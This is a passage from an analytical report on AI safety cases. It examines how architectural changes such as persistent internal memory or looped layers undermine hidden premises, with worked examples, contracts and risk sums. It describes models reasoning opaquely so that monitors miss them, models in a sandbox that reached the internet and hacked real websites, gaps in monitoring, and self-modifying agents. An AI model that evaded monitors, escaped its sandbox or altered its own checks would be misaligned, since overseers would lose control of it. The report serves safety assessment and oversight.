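The difference between context and assumption matters when a design changes. If the developer starts running each layer twice per token, the model no longer matches the context, and the old case describes a different system. If someone adds a memory of internal vectors, the assumption becomes false and the argument no longer supports its goal. Both symbols also apply to the goals below the one they are attached to, so an assessor checking a small claim also has to check the symbols higher up the diagram. However, authors can leave the symbols out, and a diagram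 with no assumptions looks the same whether its author looked for them and found none or forgot to look.

### Finding the reasons for doubt

Safety engineers search for missing conditions by looking for defeaters. Suppose a developer claims that an agent never carries a plan from one session to the next, and cites tests in which it never did. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim, such as a log of an agent resuming yesterday's plan. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, for example because the testers ran too few sessions. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim, for example because the tests were sound but the developer has since added a memory.

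A change of architecture usually creates an undercutting defeater. The old results are still true, so rereading the test report won't reveal the problem. Barrett and colleagues follow a method called Assurance 2.0. Under this method, if nobody can refute such a defeater, the affected claim becomes "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. A claim becomes "false" only if the defeater shows that it is false.

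People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving that job to challengers inside the company and then to outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch. They also provide a checklist of questions about faulty reasoning, future uncertainty, completeness and the writers' biases. One question is whether the "assumptions in individual safety cases are compatible with each other". A case based on debate, for example, needs copies of a model that share no memory. A company's case for its teams of agents might depend on a shared memory that lets one agent catch another's mistakes, so no single arrangement would satisfy both cases, even if each argument were sound.

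That question and one about the surrounding infrastructure are the closest the checklist comes to covering architecture. It has no question about whether the system still computes and stores information as it did during the tests.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI can now produce a safety case that reads well but that nobody understands. They ask the person who has to approve the system to write down what he or she doesn't understand and whether it matters, and they treat unease as a lead to a possible defeater. They tried the method in a role-play set at a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They have not yet tried the tests they devised to measure how well a decision-maker understands a case.

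Their method also includes a search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't strictly true but are true enough for the decision. This search suits architectural assumptions such as "Users get the model that we tested", which is rarely exactly true because servers round numbers differently. The assumption may be true enough for a claim about the average reply but too inaccurate for a claim about a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies. If it is listed as a falsehood, someone has to decide which kind of claim the company is making.

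### Adding up the doubts

Barrett and colleagues also calculated in 2025 how sure an assessor must be of each part of a case. The seven-day example has seven parts, counting the side-claims, and all of them have to hold. If the doubts are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each part:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95.$$

To be 95% sure of this small fragment, an assessor therefore has to be 99.3% sure of every part. To be equally sure of a complete case with fifty such parts, the assessor would have to be about 99.9% sure of each.

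This calculation, too, leaves out any hidden premise. If the fragment also depends on one that has an independent 90% chance of being true, confidence in the fragment should be about 86%, not 95%.

Barrett and colleagues accept that such figures are hard to obtain. In a study they cite, only one of 19 practitioners viewed numerical methods favorably, and 13 viewed them unfavorably. Their own experiment used 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each playing an expert, to estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The estimates were 62% for limited visibility of enhancements to a model and 67% for developers' reluctance to shut a model down. The results were repeatable, typically differing by only a few percentage points across ten repetitions, but instances of one model can all make the same mistake. The numbers are more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first than for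 deciding whether to release a model.

### Three published arguments

Complete public safety cases for frontier models are rare, so a comparison has to include different kinds of documents. The institute's cyber template uses an inability argument, which is that the model is not capable enough to do the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's actual models, including some it had not released. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sets out what developers would need before they could base a case on reading a model's reasoning.

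| | Conclusion | Architectural premises it states | Needed but not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber template, as Barrett and colleagues present it | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Few, though one defeater concerns unseen enhancements to the model | The developer controls every copy, and no realistic setting adds a tool or memory that makes the model much more capable |
| Anthropic, section on misalignment | Catastrophic risk from misaligned models is low | Harmful reasoning can occur within one forward pass; monitoring and sandboxes limit internal use | Limits on unwritten reasoning survive a change of design or settings |
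| Schulz | A monitor can catch dangerous reasoning that the model has to write down | The system uses language, computes over several forward passes and produces something readable on the way | Only readable text passes between requests, and the model runs at the depth used in the tests |

The cyber template's claim is broader than its evidence. The claim is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". Part of the evidence is that "during evaluation" the system scored no higher than a baseline called Cybersecurity Apprentice. A realistic setting might include a longer context window, new tools or a memory that builds up over many tasks, and the evaluation covers these only if the testers included them. The template's defeaters include the possibilities that scores can miss real capabilities and that attackers might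 have their own data. These are good objections to the tests, but they don't define the system that the tests were supposed to represent.

Anthropic's argument depends heavily on its first claim, that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the evidence for the claim, which includes tests showing that the models are poor at opaque reasoning (working things out without writing them down).

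Measuring what models can do without text is a better foundation than a general claim that transformers have to think out loud, because Anthropic does not have to assume that the architecture forces its models to write. If Anthropic repeats the tests, a new design with more hidden computation should score higher. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) also assessed opaque reasoning, so the company does return to the question. But the result applies only to the configuration tested, which for a looped model includes the number of loops.

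The misalignment section lists four limitations. The closest to this problem is that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". The list doesn't include changes of architecture, which can have the same effect in a model of the same size.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment includes harmful computation within a single forward pass, even if the output looks innocent. A definition based on what appears in the reasoning text would wrongly exclude misalignment that doesn't appear there.

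The report also relies on sandboxes, environments meant to isolate a model from the outside world during training and evaluation. thezvi points out that in one evaluation models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The assumption that the sandbox isolated the models had been false for some time, and the monitoring that should have revealed this did not.

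Schulz is the most explicit of the three about architecture. The proposed safety case argues first that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning, and second that a monitor will catch any dangerous reasoning it writes. Schulz says this requires future systems to have "three essential properties": they must process and generate language, use "inference-time computation beyond single forward passes", and produce something along the way that people can interpret as language, directly or through translation. Schulz also assumes that reasoning models will remain the leading kind of AI, and says the whole research agenda "hinges on this assumption". Ordinary chatbots led for only about two years before reasoning models overtook them, so Schulz set up prediction markets on whether the assumption will hold.

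Like Anthropic, Schulz replaces an assumption about hidden reasoning with a measurement. The safety case allows a model to reason in its internal vectors as long as that reasoning is not enough to cause a catastrophe. To measure this, testers have to give the model dangerous tasks while preventing it from writing out its thoughts. If they block only the official reasoning section, the model can reason in its reply, and they will overestimate what it can do without text. If they block all extra tokens, they may underestimate that ability, because some models can use even meaningless filler tokens for parallel computation.

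Such tests also assume that the model doesn't keep internal vectors between requests. A model that does can continue its unwritten reasoning from one request to the next, so a test of single requests would underestimate how much of that reasoning it can do. None of Schulz's three properties rules out this kind of memory.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments, has examined several of Anthropic's reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its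 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A METR test of OpenAI's monitoring, published the same month, found reinforcement learning runs that the monitoring did not cover.

This agreement is less reassuring about future models than about the ones in the report. If risk is low mainly because models lack the necessary capabilities, it may rise as soon as they gain them, and a new architecture is one way that could happen. A design that allowed much longer unwritten reasoning would weaken the part of the case that METR found most convincing. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its monitoring and alignment training, which METR found less convincing.

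The reviewers also called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It did neither, and they didn't change any conclusions during its checks. Reviewers who read only a report can find a gap in its reasoning but can't establish what the company's servers run.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support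 its conclusion.

METR warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that the evaluations could miss misaligned "instinctual" reasoning, which a model does not write down. Anthropic had argued that its conclusions also applied to future models within a specified scope. That scope should include an architectural condition, because evidence about one design doesn't automatically apply to another.

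### Old engineering practice and new machines

Researchers who brought safety cases to AI pointed to the method's record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if the AI version keeps the techniques behind it. Aircraft are safe, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They therefore object to AI safety cases that only justify releasing a finished model.

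Architecture is a good example of what this approach misses. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers should consider the dangers of a new architecture before anyone builds it, and mention designs that perform better but obscure the model's reasoning. The reported design of OpenAI's Astra raises that concern. By the time a company writes a case for deployment, it has already paid for the training run and can only restrict the model or abandon it.

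Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers use the notation. In the cyber template, the claim that the system "poses no risk" of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues supplied that argument in their seven-day example, and doing so raised the question of who controls the copies. This supports Feakins and colleagues' criticism, since a hidden premise is easier to find once somebody has written out the step that needs it.

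Developers can answer, on practical grounds, that their designs are secret and change much faster than aircraft. Speed is a real constraint. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman et al., 2025) was released as practice for possible future obligations, without further revision so that it would be timely. Anthropic followed it with the February report, the April update and the August report, making four assessments in about ten months. That partly answers the complaint that AI companies write a safety case once and never update it. But METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 97 days after the date the August report covers, long enough for a developer to change a model's settings or memory several times. Rapid change is also a reason to write down architectural premises, because they become false sooner.

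Secrecy justifies leaving details out of a public report, but not withholding them from a reviewer. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report for its November review. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A developer could let a reviewer check the number of loops or the form of a memory on the same terms.

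A company that builds a product around someone else's model needs a safety case for that model, as the robotics company in the 2026 trial did, but Barrett and colleagues report that "frontier AI developers do not currently make these available". The company therefore can't tell whether the developer's evidence still applies once it connects the model to its own tools and memory.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that outside audits are being planned before companies make the "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Such claims about architecture could be modest. For example, "No internal vectors persist between requests" is specific enough for an auditor with access to the servers to check, and it would reveal little about how the model works.

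## How to list the assumptions and test them

An auditor can check a claim such as "no internal vectors persist between requests" only after somebody has written it down. One method for finding such claims has four steps. Engineers already use some version of each step, but the additions in the last column and the combination of the four steps are new proposals with no track record.

| Step | Existing practice | New addition |
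|---|---|---|
| Write the system as a function | Reviewers ask for a model of the system | Question every input, output and constant |
| Draw every path for information | Car engineers map the flow of data between software components | Include weights, stored vectors and reused answers |
| Negate each premise | Safety engineers look for defeaters | Run the dependence test on every candidate, crossing out one at a time |
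| Keep a register | Component makers list their assumptions of use | Give each entry a stress test and put the result into the risk sum |

In a hypothetical example, an electricity company buys access to a language model and builds a chat agent that answers questions about bills. Customers often don't know their account numbers, so the agent can search all the customer records, as a human clerk could. The company instructs it to reveal only the customer's own data. A filter, which is a second language model, checks each sentence before the customer sees it. The harm is a leak, meaning that the agent tells a customer something private about somebody else. The company's testers ran 3,000 independent sessions with invented customers and found no leaks, so they claim that at most 0.1% of sessions will contain one.

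### The system as a function

The company first writes down what goes into a reply and what comes out:

$$(y,\, m') = F_{\theta,\,\tau,\,g}(i,\, r,\, x,\, m).$$

The inputs are the company's instructions $i$, the records $r$ that the agent can search, the conversation so far $x$, and anything $m$ that the system has kept from earlier sessions. The constants are the weights $\theta$, the sampler's settings $\tau$ and the filter $g$. The outputs are the reply $y$ and anything $m'$ that the system keeps for later. The testers' claim didn't mention $m$. Leaving a variable out of the brackets assumes that it has no effect on the reply, so the team must either include $m$ or claim that it is always empty.

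According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's safety case did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Barrett and colleagues want the description to state what is part of the system, what is part of its surroundings, and how the system can change while the claim applies.

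The team can question each symbol using guide words, short prompts that engineers apply to every part of a design. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from Germany's electrical industry association, lists some from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, including "too late", "out of sequence" and "stuck-at". "Out of sequence" could mean that the filter checks a sentence after the customer has read it, and "stuck-at" could mean that the conversation $x$ still holds a previous customer's chat when the next one logs in. Barrett and colleagues propose checking every claim and assumption in a safety case in a similar way.

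### Every path between two customers

The team then draws every route by which information about one customer, Ann, could reach a reply to another, Ben:

- The agent finds Ann's record in a search.
- The agent kept notes from Ann's session.
- The server still holds key-value vectors from Ann's session and reuses them.
- To save money, the service gives Ben a stored answer that it wrote for Ann.
- The developer has retrained the model on past chats, including Ann's.
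- The server processes both customers' requests in one batch.

The tests covered the first route, which is open by design. They did not cover notes, cached vectors, stored answers or retraining, because each test session started fresh on a fixed model. The company therefore needs premises that rule out these other routes. A diagram showing only the software components could easily omit the weights and the cached vectors, since neither looks like a channel between customers.

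In some mixture-of-experts models, Ann's requests could change which experts handle Ben's requests in the same batch, but this is a poor way to transmit an address. The team can leave the shared batch open as a route and write down the reason.

For Ann's data to leak, the agent must also have a way to send it out. If the agent gains a tool that emails copies of bills, her data could leave in an attachment that the filter doesn't check. The team therefore adds a premise that the agent has only the tools it had in the tests.

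### Negating each premise

The team now has eight candidate premises. It applies the dependence test to each by asking whether more than 0.1% of sessions could contain a leak if that premise alone were false.

Text could change after the filter approves it. For example, a later step that rewrites replies in a friendlier tone could add a detail from Ann's record. The company therefore needs the premise that approved text is final. Left-to-right generation makes this premise easy to satisfy but doesn't guarantee it, because other software may edit the text.

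Another candidate assumption is that the agent writes out its reasoning before it replies. The claim would still hold if this were false, because the testers counted leaks in replies and the filter reads replies. The team can therefore cross this assumption out. A company that relied on a monitor reading the agent's reasoning would have to keep it.

The test can go wrong when either of two premises is enough to support the conclusion. One candidate premise is that no session is long enough for the scaffold to summarise it. Another is that the scaffold copies the privacy instruction back into the context after every summary. Either premise alone keeps the instruction in the context, so the conclusion survives when the team negates just one of them, and a careless team would drop both. The remedy is to cross out one premise and run the test again on the shorter list. Once the team crosses out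 the premise about short sessions, the conclusion depends on the one about copying.

### The register

Six premises remain, and each gets a line in a register.

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Warning sign | Change that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has the same tools and records as in the tests | Tool list saved with the test report | Company | A call to an unlisted tool | A new tool or data source |
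| 2. Nothing carries over between sessions | 300 pairs of sessions, with a made-up fact planted in the first and requested in the second | Company for notes, developer for vectors | The agent uses a fact that is not in the log | A new memory, shared cache or store of answers |
| 3. The weights do not change | Version identifier | Developer | A new identifier | Any retraining |
| 4. Customers get the tested model and sampler settings | Comparison of live replies with test replies | Developer | A different model name or setting in the log | New precision, settings or provider |
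| 5. Approved text never changes | Log of approved and delivered text | Company | The two texts differ | A rewriting step, or a text diffusion model |
| 6. The privacy instruction returns after every summary | Sessions with twenty summaries | Company | A context without the instruction | A new scaffold or summariser |

The register should also record the limits of the evidence in the second column. If the agent recalls none of the 300 planted facts, for example, the testers can be 95% confident that carry-over happens in no more than about 1% of such pairs.

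Warning signs are useful only if someone stores the data that would reveal them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by its general name and received an older version in 50 of 112 batches of test cases. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model name returned with each call, so a company that discarded this field could not have noticed it.

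### Assumptions of use

The developer is responsible for several entries, and the company can't see inside the developer's servers. Carmakers have the same problem with parts they buy. ISO 26262 uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part designed without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The maker has to guess what the vehicle will require of the part and what conditions it will run in.

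According to ZVEI, the maker of a part writes its guesses into a safety manual as assumed safety requirements and assumptions of use. The carmaker must verify that the requirements match those of the vehicle and that the assumptions are true in the vehicle. If either check fails, the part is unsuitable unless the carmaker adds other safety measures. In *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the chipmaker Microchip likewise requires the firm that builds the chip into a system to verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

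Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply such assumptions with their models. They tried to use DeepMind's scheming case in their fictional robotics company's own case, and it did not fit. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google under Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The claim also covered only severe harm, which the outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. In the robotics company's case, the claim expired after three months, and moving from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would have required validating it again.

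### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract gives these conditions a mathematical form. It is a pair $(A, G)$, in which a component's engineers guarantee that $G$ will be true of its outputs whenever $A$ is true of its inputs. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the rule for joining two components with contracts $(A, G)$ and $(A', G')$. The joint guarantee is

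$$(G \lor \lnot A) \land (G' \lor \lnot A'),$$

which means that each component either meets its guarantee or has had its assumption violated. The joint assumption is

$$(A \land A') \lor (A \land \lnot G) \lor (A' \land \lnot G').$$

When two components are joined, either both assumptions hold or one of the components has broken its own contract. The contract that a user receives then omits conditions that only describe the connection between the two. For example, the developer might guarantee that no vectors persist between requests, which is one of the things the company's software assumes. The joint contract no longer needs to mention vectors. This is convenient for customers, but it can also hide an assumption, so the company's register should keep the internal entries.

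Comparing contracts can also reveal forgotten assumptions. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe two related components whose timing depends on the computer platform. Only one component's contract states the compiler configuration it assumes, which suggests that the other contract is incomplete. The electricity company's register has a similar gap. Entry 4 covers the agent's model and sampler, but it should also cover the filter, which is a language model too and whose accuracy depends on its own version and settings.

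Šljivo and colleagues separate a component's strong contracts, which must hold in every setting, from its weak ones, which hold only in some. For the chat agent, "no session can read another's memory" would be strong, and "at a temperature of 0.7, at most 0.1% of sessions leak" would be weak. Engineers must reassess all the component's contracts whenever the component or the system design changes.

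Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, bring such contracts to language-model agents. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms. One layer checks whether the robot's plan matches its instructions and the rules, a second whether the current surroundings are ones in which it may act, and a third whether its movements are safe. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the layers succeed with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

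$$P(\text{safe}) \ge \max(0,\; p_U + p_O + p_F - 2).$$

If each layer meets its contract with 99% probability, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three such layers. That argument fits a robot better than a chat agent, which has no movements to check. They also point out that a developer who replaces the model can keep the contracts but has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs, which applies to both kinds of agent.

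They also propose contracts that tolerate small violations, so that a slightly false assumption weakens the guarantee in proportion instead of cancelling it. Such a contract would suit a model that was tested at a temperature of 0.7 but runs at 0.71. But nobody yet has a good way to measure how far a behaviour is from an acceptable one when the behaviour is language.

### What six assumptions cost

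Suppose that assessors give each of the company's six assumptions a 1% chance of being false. The total risk in a session is then at most

$$0.1\% + 6 \times 1\% = 6.1\%,$$

or 61 times the figure that the testers reported. Running 30,000 clean sessions instead of 3,000 would reduce it only to 6.01%.

The figure of 6.1% is pessimistic in two ways. It treats the six failures as though no two ever happened together. If they are independent, the limit is about 5.9%, and if they always happen together, it is 1.1%. The sum also assumes that a leak is certain whenever an assumption is false. Replacing that certainty with the actual chance of a leak gives a tighter limit:

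$$P(H) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_i P(\text{not } A_i)\, P(H \mid \text{not } A_i).$$

### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

A stress test measures the last factor in that formula. Using invented customers, testers deliberately make one assumption false and count the leaks. The first six rows of the table follow the register. The last row is for cases that rely on reading a model's reasoning.

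| Type of assumption | What the testers do | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Give the agent a tool that emails bills | One bill sent to the wrong person in 59 sessions |
| Stored state | Start each session with notes about another customer | One detail from the notes in 59 sessions |
| Fixed weights | Retrain a copy on invented chats, then ask about them | One private detail from the chats in 59 sessions |
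| Sampler and serving | Use the highest temperature and coarsest rounding that the service allows | One leak in 59 sessions |
| Order of writing | Rewrite replies after the filter has approved them | One leak in the delivered text in 59 sessions |
| Text in the context | Force twenty summaries and stop copying the instruction back | One leak in 59 sessions |
| Readable reasoning | Forbid written reasoning at every depth setting on offer | The model solves over 5% of tasks that supposedly require it |

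The number 59 comes from the formula for clean samples. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, 59 clean sessions show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 5%. If all six of the company's tests are clean, the limit becomes

$$0.1\% + 6 \times 1\% \times 5\% = 0.4\%.$$

The company would need only 354 extra sessions to lower the limit from 6.1% to 0.4%. If the test with another customer's notes fails and the other five pass, the limit is 1.35%. Nearly three quarters of that comes from entry 2, so the company would know to spend its money there.

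These figures hold only for the way the testers broke each assumption. For example, carry-over through stored vectors might leak more than carry-over through plain-text notes. The company should test the worst version it considers realistic and repeat the test when that changes.

### Safeguards that fail together

Assumptions add up because the case needs all of them. Safeguards work the other way, since one is enough to stop the harm. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time, independently, they fail together in

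$$5\% \times 5\% = 0.25\%$$

of cases. Now suppose that both also fail whenever some shared assumption is false, which has a 2% chance. They then fail together in

$$2\% + 98\% \times 0.25\% \approx 2.2\%$$

of cases, nine times as often. A third safeguard with the same weakness would bring this down to 2.01%, and no number of further ones could bring it below 2%. In the company's case, the filter and a nightly search of the logs might both depend on the scaffold's record of what the agent wrote. If that record is wrong, both fail.

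Coinciding failures therefore lower the risk from a list of assumptions that must all hold, but raise the risk from safeguards meant to back each other up.

Yang measured the effect on gates, programs that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may go ahead. The test used 560 actions that a gate should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. In the formula with a shared assumption, the two judges' results correspond to a common cause that makes both fail just under 5% of the time.

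The common cause may be a flaw in how the judges work, or some actions may be hard for any judge to assess. Yang could not separate the two explanations. The rules also missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection they were not written for. Yang tested only a fixed set of examples, without an attacker who adapts to the gates. Still, the results show that a company can learn little about a pair of safeguards from testing each one alone. When Yang added a pack of cloud-computing rules, the rule set's miss rate fell by 20%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that all three judges on a panel had missed.

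*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from one specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. AI coding agents also make similar mistakes. In one study the paper describes, covering 224 problems and twelve models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

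In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether the same conditions would defeat several alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, and one in ten when they always fail together. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns to deceive early in training. They judge that training on feedback from AI and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and that training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. They attribute the overlap largely to the training process that these techniques share. They describe their analysis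 as exploratory.

A change of architecture can also defeat several safeguards at once, although none of the seven conditions is about architecture. For example, adding a memory that stores internal vectors could undermine monitoring of reasoning text, replay from transcripts, debate between isolated copies and tests that assume independent sessions. A developer who counts these as four layers of protection should check how many would still work with the new memory. The register makes this easy to check, because any assumption listed under several safeguards could defeat all of them if it turned out to be false.

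### What a developer could report

Only the developer can answer some of the questions in a register. Redwood Research proposed a reporting scheme in September 2026, about a week after the news about Astra's design. It covers two architectural questions: how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and whether AIs can pass information to one another as internal vectors.

Under the proposal, developers would regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. This includes prototypes used only internally, since a company can abandon a design more cheaply before scaling it up. Developers could instead, or as well, compare models' performance without written reasoning to their overall performance. A new design that improves performance without written reasoning unusually fast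 would deserve attention even if its depth looked modest.

Outside experts would see the developers' unredacted test results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design greatly increased depth. They would examine how often monitors catch misbehaviour in set tasks and in real use. Each developer would also publish a policy stating which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

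Parts of this exist already. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received updated answers on key claims from a risk questionnaire.

The proposal would help most with a case that depends on reasoning text. The electricity company would learn whether shared memories hold vectors, which is relevant to entry 2. It would still have to ask the developer about retraining, numerical precision and sampler settings.

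### Four objections

No list of assumptions is guaranteed to be complete. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a programmable chip that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit did not work without some parts that had no connection to the path from input to output, because it relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts of the chip. Someone tracing paths on the circuit diagram would have missed these effects.

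The company can at least estimate how many assumptions it has missed, the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose one reviewer lists eight assumptions, a second lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's assumptions, so the second list probably contains about half of all the assumptions, for a total of twelve. Together the reviewers found ten, so about two are missing. At 1% each, they add 2% to the risk. This estimate is probably too low, because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

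The 1% figures are guesses. ZVEI points out that software, unlike hardware, doesn't wear out and fail with a certain probability. A fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't, so the 1% measures the assessor's doubt about a fact that someone could, in principle, look up. But the main conclusion doesn't need accurate guesses. Even if every figure is three times too high or too low, the company's first total is still between 2.1% and 18.1%, far above 0.1%. The guesses are less reliable for deciding whether 0.4% is good enough, so an assessor who needs to decide that should look up the facts.

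Developers reasonably worry that describing a model's architecture could help a rival. Redwood accepts that its scheme would involve sharing some intellectual property and considers this worthwhile. It suggests that outside assessors could verify a depth figure without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false statements. This is weaker than inspecting the code, because it relies on employees knowing the truth and being willing to tell it. Confidential access can also restrict what assessors publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. A supplier can publish the conditions under which its product is safe without publishing the design, as chipmakers do.

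The hardest objection to answer is that the structure of AI systems may change faster than anyone can update a list of assumptions. Suppose researchers build detectors for signs of planning in a model's internal vectors. If a company later puts the same model, unchanged, in a scaffold that stores its plans in files, the detectors may not detect anything even though the whole system is planning. New architectures could make such detectors useless, and if AI systems design those architectures, people may not understand them well enough to write new assumptions.

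When people make the changes, the last column of the register is an adequate answer if it is part of the release process. The company's software can block a new version from starting until the owner of each affected entry has signed it off. That slows releases down, but a stress test of 59 sessions may take less than a day. If nobody understands a design, the company can still run the tests, but it can't be confident that it has drawn all the paths.

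A system that can modify itself may change without a release, so the register can't be relied on to detect the change. The company would have to add a premise that the agent cannot alter its own weights, tools, memory or scaffold, and enforce it with access permissions that the agent does not control. If the company can't enforce that premise, it has no fixed function $F$ to write down in the first step, and the 3,000 clean sessions may have come from a system that has since changed.
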